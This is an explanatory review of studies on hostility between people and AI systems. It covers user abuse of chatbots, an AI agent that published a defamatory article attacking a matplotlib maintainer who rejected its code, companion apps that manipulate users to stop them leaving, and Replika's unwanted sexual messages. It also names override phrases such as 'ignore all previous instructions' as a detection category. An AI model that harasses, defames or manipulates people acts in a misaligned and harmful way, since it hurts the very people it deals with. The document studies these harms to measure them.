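Customers who swear at a company's bot usually want something from the company. But people also insult and threaten chatbots when they have no such goal, and some agents pressure, harass or publicly attack people. Chat logs give a rough idea of how often people are hostile to chatbots. The evidence on hostile agents consists mostly of complaints, tests of companion apps, and one well-documented attack on a software volunteer.

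### How often people mistreat chatbots

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) searched 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models. The conversations contain about 1.5 million user messages, sent from April to August 2023 by people trying out and comparing models on Chatbot Arena and a related demonstration page.

The researchers used two detectors. One was a list of phrases in eight categories, including insults, threats, swearing, and attempts to override the model's rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The other was OpenAI's moderation software, which detects toxic content. Between them, they flagged 4.96% of messages, but many of these were false alarms. For example, a novelist's request for dialogue between gangsters will be flagged for swearing even though the novelist isn't being rude to anyone.

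To correct for this, Zeng and colleagues had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages. It judged that only 11.5% of those flagged for swearing were hostile to the assistant, compared with 30% for insults, 49% for threats and 82% for overrides. The moderation software can't tell an insult to the assistant from a request for a racist joke. The table combines the phrase list with the software's labels for harassment and hate.

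| Flagged by | Messages | Share that was mistreatment | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,300 |
| Moderation software only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,100 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,100 |

That makes about 13,500 messages, or 0.90% of the total. Multiplying each category's flags by its accuracy suggests that genuine swearing, insults and threats made up about one message in 800, or 0.13%. Attempts to override the rules and pressure for sexual content account for most of the rest of the 13,500.

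### Prepared attacks and rising tempers

Demands and attempts to override the model are most common in users' first messages. The phrase list flagged them in 1.14% of first messages and 0.53% of second ones, and the rate had risen to only 0.74% by the twelfth. Many users evidently pasted in prepared text, since 6,403 flags for overrides came from just 2,199 different messages.

In conversations with at least 12 user messages, the share of messages flagged for insults, threats or swearing rose from 0.53% at the second message to 1.25% at the twelfth. Because these are the same conversations throughout, the rise can't come from calm users leaving early. Zeng and colleagues interpret it as growing frustration, which would make it a case of escalation.

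That is plausible, but these percentages are based on raw flags. Most flags in this group are for swearing, and nearly nine in ten of those are false alarms. Some long conversations are also erotic or violent role-play, and if their language gets cruder as the story goes on, that would produce much the same curve. Checking the flags' accuracy separately for early and late messages would help settle this.

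Users were also more likely to turn hostile after the assistant apologised. The phrase list flagged 3.16% of user messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of other user messages. The link weakened but remained after the researchers accounted for users who were already hostile. More than half of the genuine apologies they checked came without a useful answer, so users may have been reacting to the lack of help.

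The detectors miss sarcasm, politely worded contempt and anything in another language. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found mistreatment in four, or 13.8%. That is more than ten times the estimate of 0.90%, but 29 messages from one part of the data are too few to show that the true rate is that high. All four involved pressure for content or role-play rather than insults. People who visit a website to test models also behave differently from people who use ChatGPT at work. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how often office workers abuse a chatbot, or how much of that abuse might carry over to their colleagues.

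### An agent attacks a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down its code. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. He described the incident in four posts, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

The agent, called MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act for days at a time with little supervision. It proposed a change that would make matplotlib slightly faster. Shambaugh closed the request because matplotlib requires that a human understand any new code, and because he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Writing up the task had taken him longer than making the change himself would have.

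The agent replied, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and linked to an article of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had searched Shambaugh's past work and personal information for material. The article portrayed him as an insecure hypocrite protecting his "little fiefdom" and presented invented details as facts. A second post advised others to "fight back". The agent later posted an apology, but the article stayed online and the agent kept proposing code to other projects.

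The article persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, generally where someone had linked to its article rather than to his account. The news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI had made up, and had to retract its report. The maintainers decided that the gain in speed was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from a human either.

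### How far did it act alone?

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh published their statement, in which they describe the agent as a "social experiment". They had told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, to blog often, and to deal with comments itself. A typical instruction was "you respond, dont ask me". They said that they had not ordered the attack or read it before it went online, and that afterwards they only told the agent to "act more professional". (The statement also includes the words "I did tell it what to say", presumably with a "not" missing.)

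The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was, because it contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had appeared in it.

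Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's activity log makes the last possibility unlikely. According to Shambaugh, the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in.

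The log doesn't rule out one short instruction from the operator, though, and no outsider has seen the messages between the operator and the agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this unprompted, but noted that it would also be easy to tell one to. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh called the operator's account "more probable than not". He also said he did not consider the article libellous, although he had earlier called it defamatory.

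So the agent probably produced the attack without an order, but a person had given it accounts and a blog, told it not to ask before replying, and kept it running for six days after the attack.

### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Companion chatbots can act against a user's wishes more subtly, by making it awkward to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a chatbot and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers then judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or describing holding the user back.

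PolyBuzz produced such replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, produced none. The researchers' overall figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and would be 31% with it. Their summary refers to "real farewells", but only the chatbots' side of these conversations was real.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

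| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Begged the user not to leave | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complained that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Protested that it had not had an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Described grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Said it had one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

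People who were told there was "one more thing" sent about 16 times as many messages as those who got a polite farewell. The ratio is high mainly because hardly anyone replied to a polite farewell. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than people who actually needed to leave.

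De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment, explained why people kept writing to a chatbot after it sent a manipulative message. They read 250 conversations in which people had replied to such a message. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving, and about 43% stayed polite. But a third of those whose arm the chatbot had "grabbed" reacted badly, and one asked, "Are you threatening me?" When a chatbot begged another participant to stay, they replied that it was about to "stop existing lol". A tactic for keeping users can thus start a quarrel with people who had been friendly. The tactics may also fail to keep users, since in a later experiment they made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others.

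### Unwanted sexual messages

Some Replika users have complained of a more serious problem, sexual harassment by the chatbot. For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play reviews of the app, written between 2017 and 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews and kept 35,105 with a negative tone. They used a language model to pick out 1,040 possible complaints of sexual harassment, then checked these by hand and kept 800.

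Among those 800 reviews:

- 177 said that the chatbot persisted with unwanted sexual behaviour.
- 106 described unwanted photos, or requests for photos of the user.
- 93 said that the chatbot made sexual or romantic advances and then offered a paid subscription.
- 85 said that safeguards had failed, such as down-voting a message or telling the chatbot to stop. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but the chatbot flirted anyway.
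- 21 came from people who said they were minors.

Another 317 gave too little detail to classify. Some reviews appear in more than one group.

Such complaints never exceeded 3% of a month's reviews. They rose sharply around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began to send selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. They peaked in December 2022, when male avatars gained the same feature. (The researchers date the peak to December 2023, but their data end before then.) Complaints then fell after the company restricted sexual features amid press criticism and action by Italy's data protection authority. This timing suggests that the company's decisions caused many of the incidents.

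The 3% doesn't measure how many users had such an experience, because someone who felt harassed might delete the app without complaining, and a user who wanted sexual chat would have no reason to complain. The hand check also covered only reviews that the language model picked out, so nobody knows how many complaints the model missed.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't confined to Replika's early versions. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts, apparently by teenagers, about companion chatbots. Some described chatbots that slipped into unwanted romantic or sexual roles. Users could also feel guilt and obligation towards a chatbot they knew was artificial, which may help explain why so many people in the goodbye experiment stayed polite.

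### Less conflict on a network of agents

Moltbook, a social network that works like Reddit, offers a way to test whether language models are generally quarrelsome. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while humans just watch. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected about a million posts and three million comments by 148,000 agents from the site's first month, and compared samples of them with samples of what Reddit users wrote.

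A language model labelled a text as conflict if the text insulted or attacked somebody, but not if it only disagreed. Posts on the two networks contained conflict about equally often, but in comments, people on Reddit were much more hostile than the agents. Most of the agents' hostile comments got no reply, and most of the replies they did get were neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents tend to disengage from conflict.

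The agents hardly engaged with anything else either. Two-thirds of all posts got no comments, and replies to replies were very rare (0.5%). To show that agents specifically avoid hostility, we would need to know how often they answered friendly comments. More than half of the posts were also standard entries in a token-trading scheme, which left little room for insults. Some of the "agents" may have been people, since Shambaugh cites an early estimate that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of Moltbook's activity.

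Hostility clustered within threads. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. Agents may have picked up the hostility from each other, or some subjects may have attracted more of it.

The comparison is still evidence against the idea that agents attack whenever they can. MJ Rathbun's operator says the agent spent time on Moltbook early on. The important difference may be that it later had a goal and a person was blocking it. Agents on Moltbook seldom need someone else's permission, so Moltbook offers little evidence about that situation.

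### Who is the conflict with?

Users were often hostile to a chatbot before it had replied. Across 24 models, harassment in the first message varied about 15-fold, even after Zeng and colleagues removed duplicates, while later harassment varied about sevenfold. Some models evidently attracted people who had come to provoke them. Other users may have been angry with the machine itself, such as those in the chat logs who called the assistant useless for repeating a mistake. Someone who tries to override a model's rules is also working against the developer who set them.

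In other cases the dispute is with whoever runs the agent. An angry customer talking to a shop's agent wants a refund from the shop, and Shambaugh had to ask the operator to shut MJ Rathbun down. Knowing that the operator can end a conflict doesn't always explain what caused it. If the operator's account is true, they were careless but had no grudge against Shambaugh.

Design explains more of agents' behavior. The simulated users behaved alike on all six companion apps, yet the share of manipulative replies ranged from 0% to 59%. In the goodbye experiment, changing only the chatbot's reply made some people angry. The Replika complaints also rose and fell as the app's features changed.

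A harmful design may not be deliberate. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and the researchers randomly picked popular ones. A chatbot playing a possessive boyfriend may grab the user's arm because another user wrote him that way. The company still decides which characters to offer and whether those characters must let users leave.

In the MJ Rathbun case, the effects of the design and the operator are hard to separate, because the operator chose or allowed the personality file, which was part of the design. To test how much the file mattered, researchers could run several hundred copies of such an agent on a closed imitation of GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, and reject all their code. Only half the copies would have the line "Don't stand down" in their files. If only those copies attacked the people who rejected them, a few careless words would have caused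 the attacks. If both halves attacked equally often, that line would not be the cause, and researchers would need to look more closely at the model or the rest of the set-up.

### A record that would show how often it happens

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) covers the attack on Shambaugh. The entry gives the date, the people and systems allegedly involved, and six reports. Four of those are Shambaugh's own posts and a fifth is the Ars Technica retraction, so they are far from six independent accounts. More importantly, the entry can't show how common such attacks are, because nobody counted the agents that had their code rejected that month and did nothing. Estimating a rate takes both numbers:

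rate = incidents ÷ occasions on which one could have happened

Replika gave manipulative replies to 31% of goodbyes. The rate per conversation is probably much lower, because only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye in three other sets of chats that De Freitas and colleagues examined.

For coding agents, a site such as GitHub could require each agent's account to declare that it is an agent and to name a responsible person in confidence. Shambaugh wants rules of this kind so that victims can trace an operator. They would also let the site count rejected proposals and check what each agent published in the following week. Even a record with no attacks would be informative, by a common rule of thumb:

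highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of occasions without an incident

After 30,000 rejections without an attack, for example, the true rate would probably be below one in 10,000.

To measure how often mistreatment occurs, chat companies would need to sample conversations at random, including those no detector had flagged, and have people review them in context. If about 0.9% of messages contain mistreatment, measuring that rate to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 35,000 messages. Reviewers should record who turned hostile first, whether the user had asked the agent to stop, and what the agent's operator had told it to do. The operator's messages are missing from the MJ Rathbun case.

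Any single method will miss some incidents, but comparing two methods can give a rough idea of the total. Suppose users report 60 cases of harassment in a month, a separate review of chat logs finds 40, and 12 cases appear in both. The review found 12 of the 60 reported cases, or a fifth. If it also found a fifth of all cases, there were about 200 (60 × 40 ÷ 12). This works only if the two methods miss cases independently. If users seldom report subtle pressure and reviewers seldom notice it, the true number would be higher than 200.
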